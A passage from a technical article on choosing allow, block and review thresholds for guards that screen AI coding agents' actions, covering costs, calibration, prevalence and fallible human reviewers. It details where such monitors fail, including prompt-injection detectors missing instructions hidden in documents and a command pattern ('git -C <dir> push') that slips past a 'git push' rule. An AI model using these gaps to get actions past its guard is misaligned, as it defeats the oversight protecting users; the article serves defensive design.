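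Let q be the chance that a false block makes the user switch the guard off. Even a guess at q can change the answer a lot. Suppose a user who switches the guard off leaves it off for 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. The guard would have had an 83% chance of catching that action, given Anthropic's 17% miss rate, so switching it off adds an expected loss of 0.83 × 500 = 415. It also avoids a loss of about 20, because the guard would have wrongly blocked about four safe actions. The net loss is 395, so B becomes 5 + 395q.

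| q | B | A/B | Block above, without review | Block above, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 0.99% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.95 | 56 | 1.8% | 89% |
| 1 in 20 | 24.75 | 20 | 4.7% | 96% |

If one false block in twenty leads to the guard being switched off (q = 1/20), the cost of a false block, B, is five times what it first appeared to be. Raising A, the cost of a false allow, doesn't restore the old ratio, because B now includes the losses from having no guard, which grow with A. A/B therefore can't rise above about 24, however large A is, and a guard without a reviewer should never block an action that is less than 4% likely to be dangerous. *PolicyGuard*'s argument that a leak is far worse than an inconvenience doesn't justify blocking an action however slight the suspicion.

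Reviews need the same correction. If one prompt in 1,000 makes the user switch off the guard, R rises from 1 to about 1.4, and the guard should allow actions with a risk below 0.28% instead of 0.2%. Prompts are far more common than blocks, so even a small chance of a switch-off per prompt adds up.

### Capping the miss rate instead

Some owners will refuse to answer the question. They may say that no number of refused commands is as bad as one leaked medical record, especially when the patient never agreed to the trade. Franc and colleagues make the milder point that the cost of rejecting a case is hard to set when errors and rejections are measured in different physical units.

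The usual alternative is *Neyman-Pearson classification*, named after two statisticians who worked on hypothesis testing. The designer chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and then solves this problem:

minimise the false-block rate, subject to miss rate ≤ α

*How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) contrasts this with minimising total cost, and notes that often the aim is only to limit the more severe error. Neither A nor B appears in that problem. The best solution ranks actions by how many times more probable the evidence would be if the action were dangerous than if it were safe, and blocks those above a cut-off. Since p rises with that ratio, the guard is still using a threshold on p.

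If the cut-off is set so that the guard misses exactly 5% of a set of labelled dangerous actions, the guard may still miss more than 5% of new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times, and the true error rate exceeded the 5% cap in about half of the runs. Their own method picks a stricter cut-off, so that the chance of exceeding the cap is small, say 5%.

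Setting a cut-off that we can be 95% confident misses at most 5% of dangerous actions requires at least 59 dangerous examples. The strictest cut-off a sample can supply is the lowest score among its n dangerous actions. With that cut-off, the chance that the true miss rate is still above 5% is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 59. Anthropic's set of real dangerous actions had 52, which is too few.

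The standard objection to capping the false-allow rate is that the cap implicitly sets a relative cost for the two errors. Suppose that tightening the cap from 10% to 5% raises the false-block rate from 1% to 3%. Among 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, the tighter cap prevents five false allows and causes about 2,000 more false blocks. A team that chooses the tighter cap is implicitly treating one false allow as at least as bad as 400 false blocks.

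Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, handle a cap on an error rate by adding a penalty to the objective for exceeding it. For any fixed penalty, the problem becomes an ordinary cost-sensitive one, in which the cost of each error is the sum of its weight and any penalty, divided by its class's share of all cases. Under a condition that they say holds in many cases, solving for the best penalty also solves the original problem.

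Dividing by how common the class is means that the same cap implies a different trade-off when prevalence changes. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous instead of 100, the same tightening would prevent 50 false allows and add about 2,000 false blocks. That is about 40 false blocks for each false allow prevented, a tenth of the earlier figure. A team that keeps one cap for every type of action is therefore weighting the same loss differently wherever prevalence differs.

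Defenders of caps can accept all of this and still prefer caps. Two managers who disagree about whether a leak is as bad as 400 refusals or 4,000 may both sign a policy that the guard must stop 95% of attempted leaks. An auditor can check that policy by running the guard on labelled leaks and counting the misses, without knowing the prevalence or anyone's opinion about costs, but has no such test for whether A is 500. Tong and colleagues add that in many fields, from network security to cancer warning systems, users already have a maximum error rate in mind.

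A team can use both by setting a cap, calculating the relative error costs it implies, and showing them to the owner. If the owner is shocked to learn that the cap means 4,000 refusals for each leak prevented, the cap is probably wrong.

When the guard can ask for review, the best rule is a cut-off on expected loss whether the designer sets R or caps the selective risk, as Franc and colleagues' result in the previous section shows. With a cap, the designer has to work out the cut-off from the constraint.

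Suppose five actions have expected losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.3 and 3, and the team caps the average loss at 0.5. The guard decides actions in order of increasing expected loss while the average stays within the cap. The first four average exactly 0.5, and adding the fifth would raise the average to 1, so the guard decides four actions and sends the last to review. It would do the same if R were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Because the cap applies to the average, the guard decides the fourth action even though its expected loss of 1.3 is above 0.5.

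A cap on selective risk doesn't limit the miss rate. If every error counts as 1 and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a guard that allows everything has a selective risk of 0.1%, so it meets a 1% cap while missing every dangerous action. Franc and colleagues mention an earlier formulation by Hanczar and Dougherty, which maximises coverage while capping the error rate for each class separately. This is closer to what a guard needs, but Franc and colleagues note that Hanczar and Dougherty didn't analyse the optimal strategy.

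### Actions that are never allowed

An owner may say that no number of needless blocks would be too many. A is then infinite, and the guard should never allow the action on its own, but it can still ask. The upper threshold, 1 − R/B, doesn't depend on A, so with a perfect reviewer an infinite A leads to "always ask". It leads to "never allow" only if the owner trusts no reviewer, not even the user.

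Claude Code has rules of this second kind. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes soft denies, which the user can clear by asking for the exact action, from hard denies, which the user can't clear. To authorise overwriting a shared history, for example, the user must ask for that overwrite specifically, because a request to "clean up the repo" isn't enough. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets outside. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

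There is a good case for hard denies, because they remove the need to judge whether the user authorised the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorisation. A softer option is to require very explicit consent, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that such a guard also rejects more genuine authorisations.

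The rule burdens users who did authorise the action. Suppose a developer wants to send a log file to an outside contractor, has permission to do so, and tells the agent so. The action is safe, but the guard blocks it every time. A better estimate of p would not help, because the rule ignores p. Anthropic says the developer must then run the command personally or leave the guarded mode. Running it personally is a minor inconvenience. Leaving the mode removes the guard from every other action too, and if the developer chooses bypass mode and forgets to switch back, the loss is the one calculated above for switching the guard off.

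Codex allows a narrower override. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation page for the guard, a user can approve one retry of a specific, recently denied action. The guard receives the approval and checks the action again. It can still refuse if the policy bars users from overriding that kind of denial, so an organisation can prohibit a few actions outright and let users override other denials.

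A hard deny also works only if the guard recognises the action. Anthropic's hard denies are written in ordinary language, and a model interprets them. The full guard missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts in Anthropic's published test. Administrators can also set rules that match command patterns before the model runs, and users can't override those. But patterns can also miss commands. In Anthropic's example, a rule that requires confirmation for any command starting with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which also pushes.

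### When the costs stay uncertain

Sometimes the owner's range is wide and the decision changes inside it. *Decision-curve analysis*, the subject of Vickers and colleagues' guide, compares the options across the whole range. For a guard, the calculation is

net benefit = dangerous actions stopped − (safe actions stopped × B/A)

The unit of measurement here is one dangerous action stopped. Two invented guards review the same 100,000 actions, 100 of which are dangerous. The lenient guard misses 20% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.5% of the safe ones. The strict guard misses 5% of the dangerous actions and blocks 5% of the safe ones.

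| A/B | No guard | Lenient guard | Strict guard | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | **30** | −405 | −9,890 |
| 100 | 0 | **75** | 45 | −899 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 80 | **90** | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 80 | **95** | 90 |

The best choice switches from the lenient guard to the strict one at a ratio of about 300. An owner who estimates the ratio at 50 to 200 can choose the lenient guard, and one who estimates it at 500 to 5,000 can choose the strict guard. An owner needs to narrow the estimate only if its range includes 300. At a ratio of 10, the strict guard is worse than no guard at all, which is easy to miss when considering only how much danger it stops.

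The table assumes a known prevalence. *Cost curves* help when prevalence is uncertain too. They plot expected cost against a single number that combines prevalence and the cost ratio. Each guard with fixed error rates has a straight line on the plot, and the best guard at any point is the one with the lowest line. Multiplying the odds of danger by ten has the same effect as multiplying A/B by ten, so the owner needs a range only for the product of the odds and A/B.

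In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Guan, Zhang and colleagues handle three-way decisions without setting error costs. Instead, they limit the share of each class that the classifier may leave undecided. They start with an undecided band that covers nearly every case and narrow it from both ends until it meets both limits. On a set of German credit records, with both limits at 10%, their method caught 72% of the positive cases it decided, while a method that assumed equal error costs caught 47%. They concede that the comparison is much weaker when the other method is given unequal costs.

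The limit on reviews of safe actions suits a guard well. Nearly all actions are safe, so a 2% limit allows about 2,000 needless prompts in 100,000 actions, a number that a team can compare with the time it has. The limit on reviews of dangerous actions makes less sense, because review may still catch a dangerous action in the review band, while one below the band runs without review. A team that adopts this method would do better to replace that limit with a cap on the miss rate.

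## Turning the guard's score into a probability

The rule needs p, the probability that an action is dangerous, but a language model doesn't supply one directly. A designer can prompt the model to write a risk score from 0 to 100, or can read off how strongly it favours "unsafe" over "safe" as its next word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, used the second method on guard models that screen chat messages:

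score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Here z is the raw value, or logit, that the model gives each word. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it measures how strongly the model favors one word over the other, which may not match how often such messages are harmful. Several of the guards tested made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

A score from 0 to 100 is also too coarse. In the running example, the guard allows actions below 0.2%. If the designer reads a score of 1 as 1%, that is five times the limit, so the guard can allow only actions scored 0. It would allow none of the ten actions in the first section's table. It would block the token upload and send the other nine to review, including running the tests.

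### Testing and repairing the score

To find out what a score means, a team compares it with labels. As an invented example, suppose a guard has scored 1,000 labelled actions and, for simplicity, uses only five different scores.

| Score | Actions | Dangerous | Observed share | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
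| 50 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| 70 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| 95 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 59% | 60% |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share against the score. A calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the guard's scores overstate the danger. Real guards produce many different scores, so the team has to group them into bins before plotting.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by the number of actions in each bin:

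ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed share − mean score|

In the table this is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.204, so the scores are off by about 20 percentage points on average.

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for a safe one. Lower is better. The raw scores get 0.169, while a guard that gave every action the same 18.6%, the overall share of dangerous actions, would get 0.151. That guard would also have an ECE of zero, although it couldn't separate dangerous actions from safe ones. The Brier score is a safer summary than ECE because it penalises both poor separation and bad calibration.

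*Platt scaling* repairs the scores by fitting an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The best fit here is a = 0.046 and b = −4.02. *Isotonic regression* does not assume an S-shaped curve and requires only that p never falls as the score rises. The observed share falls from 10% at a score of 30 to 8% at a score of 50, so the method pools those two groups and assigns both a probability of 28/300, or about 9%.

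Both repairs bring the Brier score down to about 0.10 and the ECE below 0.02. These figures understate the error on new actions, because they come from the same actions that the team used for the fit. Platt scaling needs fewer labels than isotonic regression, but it is inaccurate where the true curve differs from the shape it assumes, as it may at a score of 50. Isotonic regression creates ties, so after the repair the guard can no longer rank an action scored 50 above one scored 30.

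Published guards need this kind of correction. Among the nine that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' replies. Newer guards can be much worse on unfamiliar data. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports ECEs of 8.5%, 27.7% and 47.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard on three datasets. Its AUROC, the chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random safe one, stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The guard ranked cases about as well on the third dataset as on the first, but its scores on the third were no longer usable as probabilities.

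A plain logistic regression did better on all three datasets, with ECEs of 0.042, 0.037 and 0.087 and a similar or higher AUROC. It had an advantage because Messoudi and Mansar fitted it to 2,000 labelled examples from each dataset. Still, the result fits a finding by Sayin, Yang and colleagues in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* that, when abstaining is possible, a complex but poorly calibrated model can be worth less than a decades-old method that is easier to calibrate.

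A guard can have a low ECE even if it misses every dangerous action. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a guard that gives every action a probability of zero has an ECE of only 0.001. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a real example involving Prompt-Guard-2, a detector of prompt injection, which is text that hides instructions for the model reading it. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, the detector had a low ECE of 0.062, but its average score on the attacks was only about 9%. The overall ECE therefore reveals little about how a guard scores attacks, which are the cases that matter most. The low average doesn't prove that the detector is badly calibrated, since even a calibrated guard gives low scores to attacks it can't recognise.

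*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds a count of overconfident errors, meaning wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence. The allow decision can be checked more directly, because Messoudi and Mansar show that the share of dangerous cases among those a guard allows equals their average score plus their average calibration error. Calibration errors above the threshold don't affect this share. A team using the running example should therefore check calibration most closely for actions with repaired scores near or below 0.2%.

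### Correcting for prevalence

A correction to the guard's scores is valid only for the mix of safe and dangerous actions it was fitted on, and test sets contain a far higher share of dangerous actions than live traffic does. In the four moderation and safety datasets that Messoudi and Mansar used, 44% to 67% of the test cases were positive.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an action is dangerous are the product of two things: the odds of danger before anyone looks at the score, and how many times more common that score is among dangerous actions than among safe ones. If only prevalence changes, only the first of these changes, so

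live odds = test-set odds × (live prevalence odds / test-set prevalence odds)

Take a test set in which 66.4% of the actions are dangerous, and live traffic in which 0.1% are.

1. The prevalence odds in the test set are 0.664/0.336 = 1.976.
2. The prevalence odds in live traffic are 0.001/0.999 = 0.001001.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.000507, or about 1 in 1,974.
4. A score that means 50% in the test set has odds of 1. In live traffic its odds are 0.000507, which is a probability of about 0.05%.

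The guard in the running example would review an action at 50% but allow one at 0.05%. The table gives the same correction for other values.

| Probability in the test set | Probability in live traffic | Decision without the correction | Decision with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006% | Review | Allow |
| 50% | 0.05% | Review | Allow |
| 90% | 0.45% | Block | Review |
| 99% | 4.8% | Block | Review |
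| 99.99% | 84% | Block | Block |

On the test set's scale, the review band now runs from 79.8% to 99.987%. The corrected guard should start asking at almost exactly the probability where the uncorrected guard would start blocking. A few hundred labelled actions can't distinguish 99% from 99.99%, so the upper threshold can't be used in practice. A guard calibrated on such a set can decide when to ask, but it has little basis for blocking anything on probability alone.

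*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) has a milder example, in which the share of unsafe social media posts rises from 20% to 35%. By the same formula, a score that meant an 80% chance that a post was unsafe before the change means about a 90% chance after it.

The correction assumes that dangerous actions have the same spread of scores in live use as in the test set, and that safe actions do too. Test authors often break this assumption on purpose. Suppose they filled the safe half of the test set with tricky cases, such as deletions that the user had authorised, so that a particular score is ten times as common among safe test actions as among safe live ones. The true live odds of danger at that score are then ten times the corrected odds. The action with a corrected probability of 0.05% really has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and the guard allows it when it should ask.

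The dangerous class can change too. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model missed 1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But it missed 69% of instructions hidden in documents to make the model do a different task. Another detector, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 40% of harmless documents at its fixed threshold. Multiplying the odds by one number can't fix either problem, so the team needs labelled examples of the new kind of action.

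### CorrectGuard and the value of ranking

Privacy rules sometimes stop staff from reading live actions, so nobody can label them, and a commercial guard may return only a verdict with no score. To produce a score from outside the guard, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in the Microsoft study *CorrectGuard*, trained a second model to estimate the probability that the guard's verdict was right, given the text and the verdict.

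They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information and harmless text. Each dataset in turn served as the unfamiliar live traffic, while the second model learned only from the other twelve. They treated three open guards as black boxes, and tried several kinds of second model on each:

- GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples
- smaller language models, fine-tuned for the task
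- a small neural network that reads an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text
- the same network reading only a noisy binary fingerprint of the text, for cases where even a machine may not see the original

Each gain in the table is the second model's accuracy at judging verdicts minus the accuracy of trusting every verdict, in percentage points.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Miss rate | Best gain, prompted | Best gain, fine-tuned | Lowest ECE |
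|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 26 | 15 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 11 | 8 | 0.216 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 14 | 7 | 0.206 |

The weakest guard gained the most. The prompted model gave only a verdict of right or wrong, so the calibration figures come from the other kinds of second model. Even the best of these was off by about 21 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues describe fitting Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the familiar datasets, but they report results only for the raw probabilities, so it remains unclear whether these corrections carry over to an unfamiliar dataset.

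The ranking held up better. When a fine-tuned Phi-4 model ranked GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts by how likely they were to be right, the top fifth were right about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. The best rankings cut the AURC, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. A team that accepted the highest-ranked verdicts until 15% of those accepted were wrong could keep 37.5% to 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. With the binary fingerprints and a 10% error limit, it could keep fewer than 2% for two of the three guards.

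*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) explains why a ranking can remain useful when the probabilities are wrong. The best score for deciding when to abstain is how likely a case like this is among the classifier's correct answers, divided by how likely it is among its mistakes. Any change to the score that keeps cases in the same order selects the same cases at a given coverage. If every estimate is half what it should be, the guard still selects the same cases as it would with correct estimates, provided someone halves the cut-off too. The prevalence correction also preserves order, so a change in prevalence alone makes p wrong without changing the ranking.

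Other shifts can damage the ranking too. In CorrectGuard's tests, the second models' average AUROC ranged from 0.78 down to 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. ProtectAI-v2's AUROC fell to between 0.42 and 0.44 on instructions hidden in documents, so it tended to rank harmless documents as more suspicious than those with hidden instructions.

CorrectGuard's AURC also counts both kinds of error equally. Suppose the second model is 95% sure of two verdicts, one to allow and one to block. Both get the same rank, but in the running example wrongly allowing is 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking, so a team would want to check the allow verdict long before the block verdict. To sort verdicts by expected cost, the team would need accurate probabilities, which CorrectGuard doesn't provide. A rough alternative is to rank allow and block verdicts separately and give each kind its own cut-off.

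### Choosing thresholds from observed errors

A team that trusts its guard's ranking but not its probabilities can set thresholds by counting errors. It starts from a ROC curve, which shows, for every possible threshold, the share of dangerous actions above it and the share of safe actions above it. The *ROC-based reject rule* picks two points on this curve, one for each end of the review band, so that the total cost is as low as possible:

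cost per action = π × A × miss rate + (1 − π) × B × false-block rate + R × share reviewed

Here π is the prevalence. The scores can be on any scale, since the calculation uses only the error rates.

This example uses an invented guard that never blocks and needs only the lower threshold. The costs are for 100,000 actions, with A = 500 and R = 1.

| Review scores from | Dangerous actions reviewed | Safe actions reviewed | Cost at 0.1% prevalence | Cost at 66.4% prevalence |
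|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 10% | 11,088 | **732,000** |
| 50 | 90% | 2% | **7,088** | 3,380,000 |
| 80 | 70% | 0.3% | 15,370 | 10,007,000 |

The best of the three thresholds is 50 in live traffic but 20 at the test set's prevalence. Using 20 in live traffic would send about five times as many actions to review as 50 would. So the method doesn't require calibration, but it still needs the live prevalence. Guan and colleagues' cost formula takes the class shares from the training set, which would be a serious mistake for most guards.

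With the same costs and exact probabilities, the ROC-based rule and the thresholds on p give the same decisions. Guan and colleagues cite studies in which the ROC-based rule did better on real data, where the probabilities are only estimates.

Its main weakness is that a threshold that just meets a limit on the labelled data often breaks that limit on new cases. Tong and colleagues found the same problem with caps on the miss rate. Messoudi and Mansar tested three ways of setting a threshold in 282 settings, made up of 47 combinations of model and dataset, each with six limits on the share of dangerous cases among those allowed.

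| How they set the threshold | Settings with a measurable result | Share that broke the limit | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the raw score as a probability | 250 | 42% | 7.1 points |
| Use the observed error rate | 209 | 52% | 1.2 points |
| Use a statistical bound | 153 | 8% | 0.1 points |

Thresholds set by counting errors broke the limit slightly more often than those set by trusting the raw score, but by much less. The third method, Learn Then Test, accepts a threshold only if the labelled data support it with a set level of confidence, here 90%. Often no threshold qualifies, and the guard then has to block everything. At the strictest limit, 5%, the method found a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

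On Qwen3Guard's worst dataset, 47.8% of the prompts it allowed using the raw score and a 15% limit were attacks. Using labels to set the threshold with Learn Then Test reduced that share to 13.5%, and the guard still allowed 93.1% of the harmless prompts.

A guard for agent actions needs far stricter limits than these. To show with 90% confidence that at most 0.2% of allowed actions are dangerous, a team needs at least 1,151 labelled actions below the threshold, none of them dangerous. These actions must come from live traffic, because the dangerous share of allowed actions depends on how common dangerous actions are overall. Even then, the limit holds only on average across allowed actions.

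A threshold chosen this way also goes out of date when the scores drift. Biswas prompted a general-purpose language model to act as a detector and set its threshold on ordinary prompts. On instructions hidden in documents, the detector still ranked attacks above harmless text well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of the attacks because their scores fell below the threshold. Setting a new threshold on newly labeled examples could recover much of that loss, but it would do little for ProtectAI-v2, whose ranking had also failed.

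### When abstaining helps on average but harms a group

Abstaining can make a guard more accurate overall but less accurate on one kind of case. Jones, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues showed this for image and text classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In an example from Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, a model looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Most patients with fluid already have a drain in the chest, so the model learns to look for the drain. Letting it abstain raised its average accuracy, but barely raised its accuracy for patients with fluid and no drain, who still needed treatment. On a set of celebrity photographs, a model's accuracy on the group it classified worst fell as it abstained more.

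This happens because abstaining removes the least confident answers. Those include many of the model's mistakes when it is usually right about a group. But when it is usually wrong about a group, its confident answers are often wrong too, and abstaining keeps them. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of confidence distributions including the bell curve, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

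Here is an invented version for a guard that has rarely seen database migrations, which are commands that restructure a database.

| | Right, deciding everything | Right, after abstaining on half |
|---|---|---|
| 900 file edits | 810 of 900 (90%) | 450 of 460 (98%) |
| 100 database migrations | 40 of 100 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All actions | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 462 of 500 (92%) |

A team that looked only at the bottom row would think the review band was working well.

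Later results on guards fit this pattern, though the researchers weren't testing for it. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model gave instructions hidden in documents an average score of about 0.3%, so a review band in the middle of its scale would catch almost none of them. In CorrectGuard's tests, the plainest version of the prompted model raised Qwen3Guard's average accuracy by 8.5 points but helped on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

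Recalibrating all the scores together can still give the wrong probability for particular types of action. The same score might correspond to a 1% probability for file edits and 60% for migrations, but a single calibration curve would assign both the average, say 9%. Fitting a separate curve for each type of action would fix this if there are enough labels for each.

Jones and colleagues had the most success when they started from a model that was about equally accurate on every group before it abstained. They trained such models by minimising the loss on the worst-off group, which requires knowing the groups in advance and labelling every training example with its group. A guard's designers can group examples by the tool the agent is using or the kind of data it touches, but they can't label groups that nobody has noticed yet, such as the patients without a drain before someone looked for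 them.

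## Choosing who reviews the doubtful cases and how many to send

The rule for allowing, blocking or asking assumed a reviewer who is always right. Real reviewers approve some dangerous actions and refuse some safe ones, and they tend to get worse as they receive more prompts. A designer therefore has to decide when asking is still worthwhile and whom to ask.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Let m be the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer wrongly approves, and f the share of safe actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Sending an action to review then has an expected cost of

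R + pmA + (1 − p)fB

The first term is the cost of asking, the second is the expected loss from dangerous actions that the reviewer approves, and the third is the expected loss from safe ones that the reviewer refuses. Comparing this with the cost of allowing (pA) and the cost of blocking ((1 − p)B) gives new thresholds:

- allow when p < (R + fB) / (A(1 − m) + fB)
- block when p > ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − f)B + mA)
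- send to review in between

When m and f are both zero, these reduce to the earlier R/A and 1 − R/B. The table uses the running example's costs (A = 500, B = 5, R = 1) and varies only the reviewer.

| Dangerous actions approved (m) | Safe actions refused (f) | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.20% | 80% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.23% | 39% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.26% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.46% | 1.5% |
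| 75% | 3% | 0.92% | 1.01% |
| 86.4% | 3% | No band (0.99%) | No band (0.99%) |

The upper threshold falls far faster than the lower one rises. With a perfect reviewer, the guard should ask about an action that has a 30% chance of being dangerous, since asking costs 1 and blocking costs 3.50. If the reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten, asking about the same action costs about 16, because there is a 3% chance of losing 500, so the guard should block it instead.

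When the reviewer can make mistakes, the cost of a false allow, A, affects both thresholds. It doesn't affect the upper one if the reviewer is perfect, so an owner who considers a loss infinitely bad gets a guard that always asks. With a fallible reviewer, the same owner needs a guard that always blocks. Deleting rows from a production database is a less extreme case, with A estimated earlier at 10,000 or more. The guard should ask a perfect reviewer about a deletion that has a 2% risk. If the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions, the guard should block any deletion with a risk above 0.38%.

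A review band exists only if

R < (1 − m − f) × AB/(A + B)

The old limit on R was AB/(A + B), or about 4.95 in the running example. The new limit is the old one times (1 − m − f), the reviewer's catch rate (1 − m) minus their refusal rate on safe actions (f). Someone who refuses a third of all actions at random catches a third of the dangerous ones but also refuses a third of the safe ones. The difference is zero, so asking that person is never worthwhile, even if R is zero. In the running example, the difference has to be more than about 20 percentage points, so a reviewer who refuses 3% of safe actions must catch more than about 23% of dangerous ones.

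That sounds like a low bar, but the testers in a study by Anthropic did not clear it.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 testers it had hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work with an agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its own guard.

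| | Guard blocked it | Guard allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reported the two disagreement counts and the total number of commands stopped by the testers (143) and by the guard (937). The other cells can be found by subtraction. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the guard stopped 89%, which Willison points out means it missed 11%. If a refusal from either were enough to stop a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%.

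A miss rate of 86.4% gives the last row of the table above. The 3% refusal rate in that row comes from a different group, Claude Code's ordinary users. Since nearly all of their prompts are probably for safe actions, it is a reasonable guess at f. The lower threshold is then 1.7% and the upper one 0.9%. Because the lower threshold is above the upper one, no action is worth sending to this reviewer, and the guard should decide everything itself with the two-option threshold of 0.99%. Review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about half of what the example assumes.

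In the table, testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the guard let through (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. This matters to a team that wants people as a backstop, because the testers were worse at catching what the guard had missed. A designer who needs m for the rule should measure it on the actions the guard would send to the reviewer, since the reviewer's average over all dangerous actions can look better.

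Suppose people checked everything the guard allowed, and 1 action in 1,000 was dangerous. About a million actions would include 1,053 dangerous ones, and people would have to read nearly all of the million to stop six more dangerous actions. That is about 175,000 reviews for each extra catch, whereas a catch is worth 500 reviews in the running example.

The 13.6% may not apply to every developer. Anthropic ran the study to decide whether to make its guard the default, and published it in the announcement of that decision. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. Developers whose own work is at risk have more reason to read each command. The study also didn't compare false blocks, where a reviewer refuses a safe command. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a catch rate means little without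 the same reviewer's false-block rate.

Anthropic has some evidence from real use that supports the same conclusion. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions where the user approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the guard. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and the comparison also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

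People do better when their whole task is to look for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game, played 40,000 times, in which players approve or block an agent's commands. Players missed one in three threats. If reviewers had that miss rate and refused only 3% of safe commands, the review band in the running example would run from about 0.35% to 2.2%. But players blocked one harmless command, which frees a network port that a server is using, 43% of the time. If reviewers refused all safe commands that often, the band would shrink to between 0.94% and 1.09%. The game's commands differ from the ones in Anthropic's study, so the two miss rates aren't directly comparable.

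Some of the difference may also come from what people have to judge. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Plans may also contain more to object to, since a user can reject one for being clumsy as well as dangerous.

### When asking tires the reviewer

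The testers also got worse over a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's catch rate stayed flat. If reviewing wears people out, more prompts make each answer less reliable, and a guard that asks more often can let more dangerous commands through.

Turan built a simulation of this effect, a few months before Anthropic published its data. In his model, the chance that a reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

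r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each review after that lowers the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches, by two percentage points until it levels off at 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

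Turan ran this reviewer on his 125 labelled agent actions, using risk scores from a real language-model guard. A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it, or if the guard sends it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice the danger. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the review rate at which the least danger got through overall.

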